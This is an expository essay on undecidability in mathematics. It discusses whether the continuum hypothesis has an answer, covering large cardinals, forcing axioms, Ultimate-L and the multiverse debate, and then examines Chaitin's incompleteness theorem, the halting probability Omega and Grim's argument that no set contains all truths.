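Forcing can also make CH true again. Starting from a model in which it is false, one can add a pairing between the real numbers and the countable ordinals without adding any real numbers.

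### Why the usual ways of adding axioms do not help

Showing that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute its Gödel sentence also shows that the sentence is true. An independence proof does not establish the continuum hypothesis in this way, because no finite calculation could confirm a counterexample to it.

Adding consistency statements does not settle CH either. Passing from a universe to its L, or to a forcing extension, leaves the whole numbers and all truths about them unchanged. If a sentence of arithmetic A is consistent with ZFC, then ZFC and A together have a model. The L of that model satisfies A and CH, while a forcing extension of it satisfies A and the negation of CH. So no sentence of arithmetic that is consistent with ZFC can settle CH, including all the consistency statements that Turing's method would add.

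In 1946 Gödel thought it possible that large cardinal axioms, plus some true assertion about the size of the universe of sets, would decide every question in set theory. Large cardinal axioms assert that there are infinite sizes far beyond any that ZFC can prove to exist. A measurable cardinal, for example, is an uncountable size κ such that the subsets of a set of that size can be sorted into "large" and "small" in a way that meets three conditions. Exactly one of any subset and its complement is large, sets with one member are small, and any union of fewer than κ small sets is small.

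This programme has had a striking success. In 1925 the mathematician Nikolai Luzin asked whether all projective sets, which are built from simple sets of points by repeatedly taking complements and projecting onto fewer dimensions, have a well-defined length. He predicted that "one will never know". ZFC does not settle the question, assuming the consistency of a modest large cardinal. But if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, which are larger than measurable ones, the answer is yes. The proof goes through projective determinacy, an axiom about infinite games in which two players take turns choosing whole numbers. One player tries to get the resulting sequence into a given projective set, and the other tries to keep it out. The axiom states that, for every projective set, one of the players has a winning strategy.

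*On the Question of Absolute Undecidability* (Koellner 2009) gives three reasons to accept projective determinacy. It extends a theory that ZFC proves for the simplest projective sets to all of them. It has consequences that mathematicians later verified in ZFC alone. It also seems to answer every natural question about sets of whole numbers that ZFC leaves open.

CH concerns sets of real numbers, one level higher, and the programme fails there. In 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay proved that a measurable cardinal κ remains measurable after any forcing with fewer than κ conditions. Forcings this small can make CH true or false, so the existence of a measurable cardinal does not settle CH. The same argument works for all the familiar large cardinal axioms.

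Large cardinals imply that no set of real numbers that is definable, in a certain broad sense, has a size between that of the integers and that of the real numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* reports Donald Martin's warning against treating this as evidence for CH. The proof shows that every uncountable definable set contains a perfect set, which is as large as the set of all real numbers, but the axiom of choice implies that many other uncountable sets do not contain one.

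Finally, set theory, unlike arithmetic, has no agreed standard model to appeal to. The natural candidate would be the universe that contains all subsets of the whole numbers and all sets of real numbers. Any two models that really contain all of them agree about CH, but this assumes that "all subsets" has a definite meaning, which is the point in dispute. *Satisfaction is not absolute* (Hamkins and Yang, 2013) reports the set theorist Joel David Hamkins's complaint that such arguments are circular, even for the whole numbers, because they explain a fairly clear notion in terms of arbitrary subsets, which are less clear.

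### Gödel's case for an answer

Gödel did not always think set theory's open questions had answers. In 1939 he considered it very plausible that V = L was absolutely undecidable, and expected set theory to split in two, as geometry had. Koellner suggests making this precise by supposing that the only legitimate new axioms are those expressing the idea that the universe is too large to describe, so that anything true of the whole universe is already true of some level of it. The main axioms of this kind remain true in L and after small forcings, so they cannot settle V = L.

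Gödel later accepted a second kind of reason for adopting an axiom. He wrote that an axiom need not be evident in itself if it has many verifiable consequences, simplifies proofs and solves problems. Mathematicians would then accept it as they accept a well-established physical theory. Dana Scott proved in 1961 that one proposed axiom, the existence of a measurable cardinal, refutes V = L. Gödel expected that new axioms would one day refute CH. After Cohen's proof he told Church that realists need not expect any permanent split, as long as mathematical intuition and other rational criteria guided their choice of axioms.

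His view assumes that the concept of a set is definite enough to make CH true or false. If it is, the independence of CH shows only that ZFC describes the universe of sets incompletely. The independence result does not support this assumption, but the history of Luzin's question gives it some support, because an expert declared that question unanswerable and later mathematicians found an answer with good reasons behind it.

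### Axioms that would decide CH

W. Hugh Woodin has done the most to develop Gödel's programme beyond large cardinals. His first major proposal concerned sets that have at most ℵ₁ members, whose members have at most ℵ₁ members, and so on. Whether CH is true depends only on these sets. Woodin looked for an axiom that would settle every question about them in a way that forcing could not change. Assuming large cardinals and his Strong Ω Conjecture, he proved that such an axiom exists and that every such axiom makes CH false.

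He singled out one of these axioms, called (∗) or "star". Roughly, (∗) implies that every statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that ..." about these sets is true if it could consistently hold, where "consistently" takes account of forcing. If (∗) is true, there are exactly ℵ₂ real numbers.

Forcing axioms have a different origin. Martin's Maximum is the axiom that if a forcing from a certain very wide class could add an object that meets ℵ₁ given requirements, the universe already contains one. It also implies that there are ℵ₂ real numbers. For years it was unclear how Martin's Maximum and (∗) were related. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler published a proof that a strengthened form, MM⁺⁺, implies (∗). *Strong forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (2023) describes (∗) as a kind of algebraic closure. Just as every polynomial equation has a solution among the complex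 numbers, the sets in question already include solutions to the problems that one could consistently solve by adding more sets. MM⁺⁺ is a geometric approach to the same goal.

Two axioms with such different origins fit together, which is evidence that neither is an arbitrary choice and weaker evidence that they are true. Both rest on the idea that the universe should be as full as possible, which does not clearly favour either answer. Adding real numbers makes CH false, but adding pairings between existing sets makes it true. Woodin proved in 1985 that, given suitable large cardinals, CH settles all statements of its logical form in a way that forcing cannot change. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a possible but less complete parallel to the case against CH, and calls the matter "somewhat unsettled".

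Woodin's later proposal favours CH instead. Gödel's L is easy to analyse, but it is too small to contain measurable cardinals. Set theorists have built larger models in the same style, each of which can contain some large cardinals but not all of them. Woodin discovered that if this method ever produced a model with a supercompact cardinal, which is much larger than a measurable one, that model would also contain all the known larger cardinals. The axiom V = Ultimate-L states that the universe is a model of this kind, and *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (2024) explains that it implies CH.

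| Axiom added to ZFC | Consequence for CH |
|---|---|
| V = L | True |
| Standard large cardinal axioms | Left open |
| MM⁺⁺ | False: there are ℵ₂ real numbers |
| (∗) | False: there are ℵ₂ real numbers |
| V = Ultimate-L | True |

Recent work on HOD, another universe due to Gödel, has made Ultimate-L less secure. HOD consists of the sets definable from ordinals whose members, members of members and so on are also definable from ordinals. Woodin proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, which is a very large kind of cardinal, the full universe is either very close to HOD or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture is that ZFC proves it is close. Because the conjecture is about what ZFC proves, a consistent theory in which the universe is far from HOD would refute it.

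*Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024) introduced exacting cardinals, which imply that some sets are not in HOD. If an exacting cardinal can consistently exist alongside an extendible one, the combination refutes the HOD Conjecture and a weak form of Woodin's conjecture about Ultimate-L. The combination is consistent if certain still larger cardinals, which contradict the axiom of choice, are consistent with the remaining axioms. V = Ultimate-L implies that every set is in HOD, so anyone who accepts exacting cardinals must reject V = Ultimate-L. Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) presented the new cardinals as a challenge to a long-standing plan to define the mathematical universe. Research on them continued in *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026). Exacting cardinals weaken the best current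 argument that CH is true, but they do not show that it is false.

### Many universes of sets

Hamkins thinks the search for an axiom that decides CH is a mistake. In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011) he argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. CH is true in some of these universes and false in others. *Formalism 25* (2025) notes that Hamkins still considers himself a realist. He accepts that universes of sets exist and denies only that there is a unique one.

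Hamkins's main evidence is the experience of set theorists since 1963. In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), he compares CH to a light switch that set theorists can turn on and off by moving to ever larger forcing extensions. The "dream solution" would be an obviously true principle that decides CH, and Hamkins argues that nobody can now find one. If a principle implied that CH was false, it would rule out universes with CH that set theorists know well and consider legitimate, so they would no longer regard the principle as obvious. He therefore thinks that CH is already settled, and that the answer is what we know about where it holds and where it fails.

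The argument assumes that forcing extensions are real universes of sets. Someone who believes in a single universe will reply that nothing can be added to a universe that already contains every set. On this view, Cohen's construction produces models inside the one universe, and CH can be true in some models and false in others without being indefinite, just as "PA is consistent" is definite even though it is false in some models of PA. Hamkins can answer that universes with and without CH seem equally natural, whereas models in which PA is inconsistent contain a supposed proof of a contradiction that is plainly not a proof. This is a real difference, but how natural a model seems is weaker evidence than a proof that it exists.

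Our sense of which axioms are natural may also depend on history. In a talk at the University of Notre Dame, *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2026) imagined a different development of calculus. If Newton and Leibniz had worked with a rigorous system of infinitely small numbers, later mathematicians would have wanted axioms that determine this system uniquely. They might have regarded CH as indispensable because it does so. The example makes it harder to trust our intuitions about CH, though a belief that arises by historical accident can still be true.

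A more cautious pluralist might accept large cardinals and count as true only what holds in every universe reachable by forcing. On this view Luzin's question has an answer but CH does not. Woodin objects that, if his Ω Conjecture holds, a large class of truths about this collection of universes reduces to truths about sets below one fixed size. That would conflict with the idea that the universe of sets is too rich for any such part of it to describe. The pluralist cannot dismiss the conjecture as having no answer, because forcing never changes whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that pluralists probably have to admit that some statements have definite answers even though forcing can change whether they are true, and then explain why CH is not one of them.

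### Is the question vague?

Feferman held that CH is inherently vague because it depends on the concept of an arbitrary set, which he thought was underdetermined. He saw no way to sharpen that concept "without violating what it is supposed to be about". On this view, restricting sets to L would answer a different question.

Feferman also proposed a formal test. He would apply classical logic to definite questions and intuitionistic logic, which does not assume the principle "A or not A", to the rest. He described a set theory T that treats the real line as a definite set but does not assume that every set has a set of all its subsets, and he conjectured that T does not prove "CH or not CH".

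Rathjen proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014). T contains some classical logic and can prove "A or B" without proving either, so the conjecture does not follow from the independence of CH from ZFC alone. Rathjen interpreted proofs in T as instructions for a generalised kind of computation over universes similar to L. A proof of "CH or not CH" would yield a computation that picks one of the two. He then designed two such universes that give conflicting information about CH, so the choice would lead to a contradiction.

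The theorem shows that the distinction Feferman drew is coherent and that CH counts as indefinite under it. But T was built around that distinction. It proves "A or not A" for every statement that refers only to whole numbers and real numbers, including the one Luzin asked about, and it does not assume this for statements about arbitrary sets of real numbers. Someone who thinks these sets form a definite collection has no reason to accept T's logic as a test of whether CH is definite. Rathjen leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about CH.

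Field reached a similar verdict without changing the logic. In a mailing list message, Field (1998), *Re: LEM and determinate truth value*, he compares CH to the claim that George is bald when George is a borderline case. "George is bald or not bald" is true because it holds however we make "bald" precise, but it does not follow that he is determinately one or the other. Mathematicians can therefore keep asserting "CH or not CH" even if CH has no determinate truth value, and only the philosophical commentary on their work has to change.

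### The threat to arithmetic

The quickest argument that CH has no answer, which is that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it, undermines itself. It assumes that a mathematical sentence is determinately true or false only if accepted axioms settle it. If ZFC is 1-consistent, it does not settle its own consistency either, so by the same assumption there would be no fact about whether ZFC is consistent. But CH is independent of ZFC only if ZFC is consistent, so the argument relies on a fact that its own assumption rules out.

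The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar objection to the view that every consistent theory describes an equally legitimate universe. To show that PA together with "PA is inconsistent" has a model, we have to assume that PA is consistent, which is false in that model. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) argues that consistency alone is too weak a reason to accept a theory of arithmetic.

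The pluralist needs a premise that applies to CH but not to arithmetic. The most promising one is that a question has no answer if forcing can switch its answer between yes and no, since forcing never changes the truths of arithmetic. This premise exempts arithmetic but does not explain why arithmetical questions have definite answers. Feferman's explanation was that our conception of the whole numbers is completely clear.

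*Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* (Franzen, 1998) summarises Field's attempt to use physics to explain how "finite" gets a definite meaning. If time has no end, and only finitely many events at least a second apart can fit between any two moments, then a collection is finite exactly when we can match its members with events that are at least a second apart and lie between an earliest and a latest event. If our physical vocabulary is also definite, it fixes the meaning of "finite", and with it the meaning of "whole number". Nothing similar seems to fix the meaning of "all sets of real numbers".

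Franzén objected that the assumption about time already uses the word "finite", so anyone who doubts that the word has a definite meaning will doubt that the assumption does. Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, agreed that the argument would not persuade such a person. He had written it for people who are confident that "finite" is definite but puzzled about how it could be, given that whatever we say about it also has non-standard models. If the physical assumptions turn out to be false, Field thinks we must live with the conclusion that "finite" is radically indeterminate. That is hard to accept, because the discovery that time will end would be a strange reason to stop believing that PA is either consistent or inconsistent.

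Hamkins and Yang challenge Feferman's explanation itself. They proved that two models of ZFC can have the same whole numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, and still disagree about which sentences of arithmetic are true. The proof starts from a model whose "whole numbers" include non-standard ones. Because arithmetic cannot define its own truths, there are two sentences, one true in the model and one false, that share all their arithmetical properties. Some rearrangement of the numbers puts the false sentence in the place of the true one and keeps all sums and products the same. Relabelling the whole model accordingly gives a second model with the same numbers, sums and products, in which the originally true sentence is false. Hamkins and Yang conclude that truths about the numbers need not be definite even if the numbers themselves are.

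The sentences on which the models disagree have non-standard length, so nobody could write one down. Two models with the same whole numbers agree on any sentence of ordinary length, such as "PA is consistent". Hamkins and Yang reply that appealing to ordinary length assumes that "ordinary" is definite. The logician Roman Kossak objects that a sentence means different things in the two models. Hamkins and Yang answer that its meaning depends on its structure, which both models share, and cite an example by James Schmerl in which no rearrangement of the numbers relates the two models.

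Their theorem shows that a definite structure is not enough without a definite notion of a finite sentence. But people who believe in definite whole numbers usually believe in that notion for the same reason. The theorem gives no example of an ordinary arithmetical question without an answer. CH is different, because forcing can change whether a short sentence that anyone can write down is true.

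### Is CH absolutely undecidable?

Van Atten and Kennedy divide the sentences that ZFC leaves open according to what could settle them. We can see that some, like Gödel's, are true by reflecting on the proof that they are independent. The continuum hypothesis is not one of these. Nobody knows whether some evident extension of ZFC decides it or whether human reason cannot decide it.

Koellner points out that to show a sentence is not absolutely undecidable, one only has to find and justify an axiom that settles it. Showing that a sentence is absolutely undecidable is harder, because one would have to describe every justification that people could ever accept and prove that none of them is enough. Koellner saw no solid argument of this kind for any sentence, and no clear scenario for how one might go.

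Set theorists remain divided about which axiom to add, and whether to add one. As Wolchover reported in May 2026, Alvir thinks CH provides "very little evidence" that absolutely undecidable problems exist, since it may be a statement nobody has decided yet. She suggests mathematicians might settle it with a single new axiom, an infinite scheme of axioms, a different logic, or some technique nobody has thought of. This is a fair reply to people who infer from Cohen's theorem that the question is hopeless, but pluralists such as Hamkins rely on more than the lack of a proof.

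Even if the pluralists are right, CH is not an example of a truth beyond human knowledge. Koellner considers the possibility that set theory ends up with two rival theories that disagree about CH, where forcing translates each into the other. If there is no meaningful difference between them, CH is not a genuine question, and there is nothing left to know. If there is a difference, there may also be reasons to prefer one of them.

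## Chaitin's number and facts said to be true for no reason

If the pluralists about set theory are right, the continuum hypothesis has no answer. The American computer scientist Gregory Chaitin drew a different conclusion from another family of undecidable questions, about the binary digits of a number he called Omega. Each of these questions has a definite answer, provided that every computer program either halts or runs forever, but Chaitin thinks the answers are true for no reason.

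### The shortest program for a string

The program-size complexity of a string of 0s and 1s, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and halts. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly cannot be printed by a program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Chaitin calls strings that cannot be shortened much "random" or "lawless".

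The complexity of a string depends on the programming language. But a program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose language into another, so switching languages changes every string's complexity by at most a constant.

### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin (1974) applied this measure to formal systems. His theorem, as stated in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), is that for every consistent formal system F containing Robinson arithmetic, there is a number c such that F proves no statement of the form "string s has complexity greater than c". Only finitely many programs have c bits or fewer, so infinitely many strings have complexity greater than c, but F cannot prove this of any of them.

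The proof resembles a paradox about "the first number that nobody can name in fewer than a billion words", a phrase that names the number in far fewer. For any c, we can write a program that lists the theorems of F until it reaches one of the form "s has complexity greater than c", then prints s and halts. The program consists of a fixed part and the number c, which takes only about log₂ c bits to write, so for large enough c the whole program is shorter than c bits. If it found such a theorem, it would print s, so s would have complexity less than c. Because the computation is finite, F could also prove this, contradicting its own theorem. So if F is consistent, the program never finds such a theorem.

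Most of the fixed part lists F's theorems. Let the complexity of F be N, the length of the shortest program that lists them. The argument then gives a bound of N plus a constant that is the same for every system.

A computer can calculate a suitable c from a description of F. But *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* shows that no algorithm can produce, for every such F, a string whose complexity is greater than c. Gödel's proof, by contrast, shows how to construct the unprovable sentence. A long enough string of coin tosses would almost certainly have complexity greater than c, but F could not prove that it did. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, suggests that the theorem really means that if we define randomness strictly enough, we lose the ability to certify it.

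### Does the bound measure a theory's strength?

Chaitin took the theorem to mean more than this. He wrote that nobody could derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms, and that incompleteness occurs because unprovable sentences contain more information than the axioms do.

Read literally, the slogan is false. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, recounts an argument that Don Fallis published in 1996. A system proves infinitely many theorems, but only finitely many sentences are simpler than the system, so most of its theorems are more complex than it is. For example, "n = n" is trivial to prove, but it is very complex if n is a long number without any pattern. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, thinks the slogan confuses the complexity of a theorem with the complexity that the theorem attributes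 to something else. As Raatikainen points out elsewhere, a Gödel sentence only needs to contain information that the system lacks, not more information than the system contains.

A more modest idea is that the bound c measures how strong a theory is. van Lambalgen (1989), in *Algorithmic information theory*, was probably the first to criticise Chaitin's interpretation in print. He concluded that the complexity of axioms is not a good measure of information, and that "Chaitin's mathematics does not support his philosophical conclusions". Raatikainen strengthened the criticism with several examples:

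- One can add complicated definitions to a simple theory. Its axioms become as complex as one likes, but it proves nothing new about numbers, and its lowest bound stays the same.
- One can add to Robinson arithmetic a finite list of true statements, each to the effect that a particular program never halts. With enough of them, the bound exceeds that of second-order arithmetic, a theory strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. The enlarged system still proves hardly any mathematics.
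- One can design a programming language in which the bound is zero for every sound system from Robinson arithmetic to ZFC.

Raatikainen admits that his specially designed languages are bizarre, but he denies that any language is the natural one. The first example does not depend on which language is chosen. He traces the lowest bound to the first non-halting programs that the theory cannot prove never halt, and which programs come first depends largely on arbitrary choices in the coding.

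These examples don't contradict Chaitin's inequality. Once we fix a language, no system of complexity N proves that a particular string has complexity greater than N plus a constant. But systems of equal complexity can fall short of this limit by very different amounts, and how close a system comes has little to do with how much mathematics it proves.

Chaitin partly conceded the point in 1992, accepting that any axioms with infinitely many theorems yield theorems of arbitrarily high complexity. He restated his principle to cover only theorems asserting that a specific object has high complexity. Salehi replies that the restated principle is just the original theorem. Calude and Jürgensen (2005), in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to save the original principle by scoring each sentence by its complexity minus its length. Salehi refutes this with sentences of the form "if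 0 = 1, then S". Adding "if 0 = 1, then" to S hardly changes its score, so if S scores far above the supposed limit, the longer sentence does too. But the longer sentence is a truth of logic, which every theory proves.

Salehi also shows why no similar count of bits will work. If no theory may prove a sentence that scores higher than the theory, truths of logic must have the lowest score and contradictions the highest. A whole-number score then has only finitely many possible values, too few to distinguish the infinitely many theories of arithmetic. Porter examines a newer strategy for vindicating Chaitin and finds it more promising than the earlier ones, but concludes that it fails too.

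### Omega

Chaitin's second result turns the halting problem into a single number. It requires a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so that the computer can tell where a program ends. Suppose we produce a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Omega is the chance that the result is a program that halts:

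Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt.

If the only halting programs were 0, 10 and 1100, Omega would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16, or 0.1101 in binary. In a general-purpose language, infinitely many programs halt, and Omega's digits never settle into a pattern. Each such language has its own Omega.

We can approximate Omega from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p halts. The total converges to Omega, but no algorithm can compute how close it is.

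Someone who knew the first n bits of Ω could solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. Let Ωₙ be the number those bits represent, which is less than Ω by at most 2⁻ⁿ. The person could run all programs in parallel, adding 2⁻ᵏ to a total whenever a k-bit program halts, until the total exceeds Ωₙ. Any program of up to n bits that is still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω.

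A few thousand bits of Omega would therefore be enough to answer many mathematical questions. Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, reports a calculation that the first 7,780 bits of one version of Omega contain the answer to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, then unproved, is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts. Extracting the answer would take unrealistically long, because the time needed grows faster than any computable function of the number of bits.

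This is also why a formal system F can determine only finitely many bits of Omega, assuming that whatever it proves about them is true. Suppose F could determine the first n bits for every n. A program could list F's theorems until it had the first n bits, use them to find everything that programs of up to n bits print, and then print a string that is not among those outputs. That string would have complexity greater than n. But the program that printed it needs only a fixed part and the number n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits, which is a contradiction. F can't determine infinitely many scattered bits either, because a program could then fill those in and need only the remaining bits as data, which would compress Omega. In *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, Chaitin bounds the number of bits F can determine by the complexity of F plus a constant.

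### Which bits can be known

For some Omegas, ZFC cannot determine even one bit. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine, in effect a programming language, whose Omega has this property if ZFC proves only truths about arithmetic. Barmpalias explains that Solovay used a fixed-point construction, the kind of self-reference that also produces Gödel's sentence. Cristian Calude then proved that every Omega is the halting probability of some machine for which ZFC can determine at most an initial run of 1s. ZFC may be able to determine those 1s because the total probability of the programs found to halt so far can only rise. Once it passes 1/2, for example, the first bit must be 1.

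Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, nevertheless calculated the first 64 bits of a particular Omega. They generated every program of up to 84 bits in a compact language, ran each for up to 100 instructions, and proved that those still running would never halt. Longer programs could affect the early bits, because many small amounts can add up and carry into a higher digit. They showed that all longer programs together add less than 2⁻⁶⁸, which leaves the first 64 bits certain. They note that the method does not scale, because nobody can prove in general that long-running programs never halt.

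Their result is compatible with Solovay's because many machines have the same halting probability. The Omega they worked on is less than 1/100, so by Calude's theorem it is also the halting probability of a machine for which ZFC determines no bits at all. ZFC can prove the values of this number's first 64 bits under one description but none of them under another, so what ZFC leaves open depends partly on how we specify Omega.

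### True for no reason

Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, concluded that "God plays dice in pure mathematics". He described the bits of Omega as true for no reason, "no reason simpler than they are", and thought they refuted Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing is true without a reason. Scientific American's *The Limits of Reason* (2006) said that Omega "smashes hopes" for a mathematics in which every true fact is true for a reason.

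Chaitin's argument starts from an idea he found in Leibniz and the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Some equation passes through any finite set of points, so an equation explains their arrangement only if it is much simpler than the points. Chaitin thinks the reason for a mathematical truth is its proof from axioms. Determining N bits of Omega takes a theory of about N bits, so one can do little better than assume those bits as axioms. To conclude that they are true for no reason, he also needs the premise that a mathematical fact has a reason only if it follows from something simpler than itself.

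Each bit of Omega depends entirely on which programs halt, and each program follows its instructions at every step. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, points out that a deterministic procedure generates every bit by trial and error. It reports the n-th bit of a running total and revises its answer whenever that bit changes. After finitely many revisions the answer is correct for good, although nobody can tell when that has happened. Raatikainen thinks this casts doubt on a definition of randomness that includes such sequences. Another response is to keep the definition without taking it to imply chance, since "random" here means incompressible and no bit of Omega could have turned out differently.

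Chaitin could answer that a fact can be determined without being explained. We can establish the first n bits of Omega by running programs until the total is high enough, if we also know that it never rises above a certain fraction. That last claim covers infinitely many stages of the computation, and it might hold at each stage for a different reason, with no connection between the reasons. We would reasonably call such a truth a coincidence, even though nothing happened by chance.

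But Chaitin's theorem does not show that any particular bit is like this. The claim that the total never rises above a certain fraction has the form "no number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically, so by Turing's 1939 theorem some extension of Peano arithmetic (PA) by consistency statements proves it. Every system leaves some bits unsettled, but it does not follow that there is one bit that no acceptable system settles. That would follow if a single formal system contained every proof people could come to accept, which is one of the possibilities Gödel's disjunction leaves open.

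Raatikainen (2006), in the mailing-list message *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, similarly objects that Chaitin confuses provability in general with provability in a particular system. He also criticizes the official definition, by which a truth holds for no reason if it does not follow from anything simpler. Many simple theorems would then hold for no reason, because the axioms needed to prove them are more complex than the theorems, and he finds this "quite preposterous". In the same discussion, Koskensilta (2006) reported Franzén's objection that neither "true for a reason" nor "true for no reason" has a clear meaning in mathematics.

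The theorem also doesn't show that a single short statement, such as "the thousandth bit is 1", is true for no reason, because incompressibility is a property of long strings. It does show that no formal system accounts for the whole sequence of bits. If explaining means compressing into axioms, then the sequence has no complete explanation. But its one-line definition, together with the facts about which programs halt, fixes every bit.

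Chaitin also described his work as "the strongest possible version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem", but Raatikainen's 2000 paper shows that it is not. Someone who could solve the halting problem could calculate every bit of Omega, but still could not always tell whether a program halts on infinitely many inputs. Similarly, suppose we add to PA every true sentence of the form "no number has property P". The resulting theory, whose axioms no computer could list, settles every bit of Omega but does not prove the theorem about colourings of finite sets that Paris and Harrington showed to be unprovable in PA. In this sense, an ordinary-looking theorem of combinatorics is harder to prove than any fact about Omega's bits.

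### Mathematics as an experimental science

Chaitin also argued that if mathematical truth is infinitely complex and every formal system has finite complexity, mathematicians should keep adding axioms, including ones that are useful but not self-evident. They would then work more like physicists, who accept laws because of what they explain, an approach he called "quasi-empirical". *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) quotes his remark that a fixed system for all of mathematics would have turned it into "a frozen cemetery". He suggested three candidates for new axioms: that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve), projective determinacy, and versions of the Riemann hypothesis.

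The proposal does not depend on Omega, since Gödel had already argued that fruitful consequences can justify an axiom. The method also does not help with Omega itself. As Barmpalias explains, no computable betting strategy can predict Omega's bits, so the known bits provide no evidence about the next one, and assuming the value of a bit explains little else. Most questions that interest mathematicians are different. For example, numerical evidence supported the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody now needs to adopt it as an axiom because a proof found with AI settled the original version in November 2026.

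Chaitin told an audience in Milan in 2006 that he had tried to show that incompleteness is serious and that mathematicians should work somewhat differently, but that he had not been able to make the case watertight.

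## Whether there is a collection of all truths

No formal system accounts for all the bits of Chaitin's Omega, but mathematicians can still treat the whole sequence of bits as a single object. The philosopher Patrick Grim thinks that truths in general cannot be treated this way. In a 1984 paper, he argued that no set contains all truths. *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (Grim 1988) combines this argument with others that start from Gödel's theorem.

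### Cantor's theorem

A subset of a set is any selection of its members, including none or all of them. Cantor's theorem states that every set has more subsets than members. For a finite set we can confirm this by counting, but infinite sets need a general proof, because an infinite set can have the same size as one that seems larger. The even numbers, for example, can be paired one-to-one with the whole numbers.

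Three truths are enough to show how the proof works:

- t₁: Snow is white.
- t₂: Seven is a prime number.
- t₃: Paris is in France.

Let T be the set of these truths, and try to pair each truth with a subset of T:

| Truth | Its subset | Does the truth belong to its subset? |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | {t₁, t₂} | Yes |
| t₂ | {t₁, t₃} | No |
| t₃ | { } | No |

The truths that do not belong to the subsets paired with them form the subset {t₂, t₃}, which does not appear in the table. This subset differs from the one in each row because exactly one of the two contains that row's truth. Any other pairing would also leave out the subset formed in this way.

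The same step works for infinite sets. Given any pairing of a set's members with its subsets, let D contain the members that do not belong to the subsets they are paired with. If D were paired with some member d, then d would belong to D exactly if it did not. So every pairing leaves out at least one subset.

### From subsets to truths

Grim adds that each subset yields a different truth. The subset {t₁, t₂} yields the truth that t₁ belongs to it, and {t₂, t₃} yields the truth that t₁ does not belong to it. The eight subsets of T therefore yield eight truths, but T has only three members. If some set contained all truths, it would contain every truth that its subsets yield, so it would have at least as many members as subsets. Cantor's theorem rules this out. Adding the missing truths produces a larger set with more subsets, and that set also leaves out some truths.

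Lampert and Waldrop, in *Grim Variations*, show that three assumptions are enough for a contradiction:

- Some set S contains all truths and nothing else.
- Every subset of S has a truth associated with it, such as the truth that all its members are true.
- Different subsets have different truths.

Let R contain each of these associated truths that does not belong to its own subset. R is a subset of S, so it has an associated truth r. If r is not in R, then it does not belong to its own subset, so it is in R. But if r is in R, then by the definition of R it does not belong to its own subset, which is R.

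This version does not compare sizes, so it also works in weaker set theories that do not guarantee that every set has a set of all its subsets. Christopher Menzel had proposed using such a theory to keep a set of all truths, and Grim (1986) answered him with a related argument in *On Sets and Worlds*.

Grim concluded that there is no omniscient being, because everything such a being knew would form a set of all truths, and there is no such set. On his view, knowledge has no maximum, just as there is no largest whole number. Many philosophers also describe a possible world, a complete way things could be, as a set of propositions to which nothing more can be added without contradiction. The actual world would then be the set of all truths, so Grim concluded that on this account there is no actual world. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "the world is the totality of facts", and Grim thinks he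 was wrong because there is no such totality. In his 1991 book *The Incomplete Universe*, Grim concluded that the universe, thought of in terms of its truths, is "essentially open and incomplete".

### How the argument differs from Gödel's

Grim's separate argument from Gödel's theorem concerns an ideal knower who starts from some basic truths and knows everything that follows from them. The basic truths can include any amount of physics and biochemistry, as long as a computer could list them. If they also include elementary arithmetic, the knower's knowledge forms a formal system that lacks some truth of arithmetic, so Grim concludes that such a knower cannot know everything.

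Grim acknowledged that this does not rule out omniscience, since a computer might be unable to list what God knows. He suggested that theologians might welcome the result as support for the doctrine that people cannot comprehend a divine mind.

Gödel's theorem also does not rule out a set of all the truths it concerns. ZFC proves that the set of all true sentences of arithmetic exists, although no computer program can list exactly those sentences. The Cantorian argument does not apply to this set because arithmetic has too few sentences to have a different one for each subset. Grim notes that his argument works for a limited kind of truth only if truths about sets of those truths are also of that kind.

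Grim also argues that a language that can describe its own predicates cannot express every truth. Such a language describes at least as many things as it has predicates. If every set of those things counts as a property, then by Cantor's theorem they have more properties than there are things. The language therefore lacks predicates for some of those properties.

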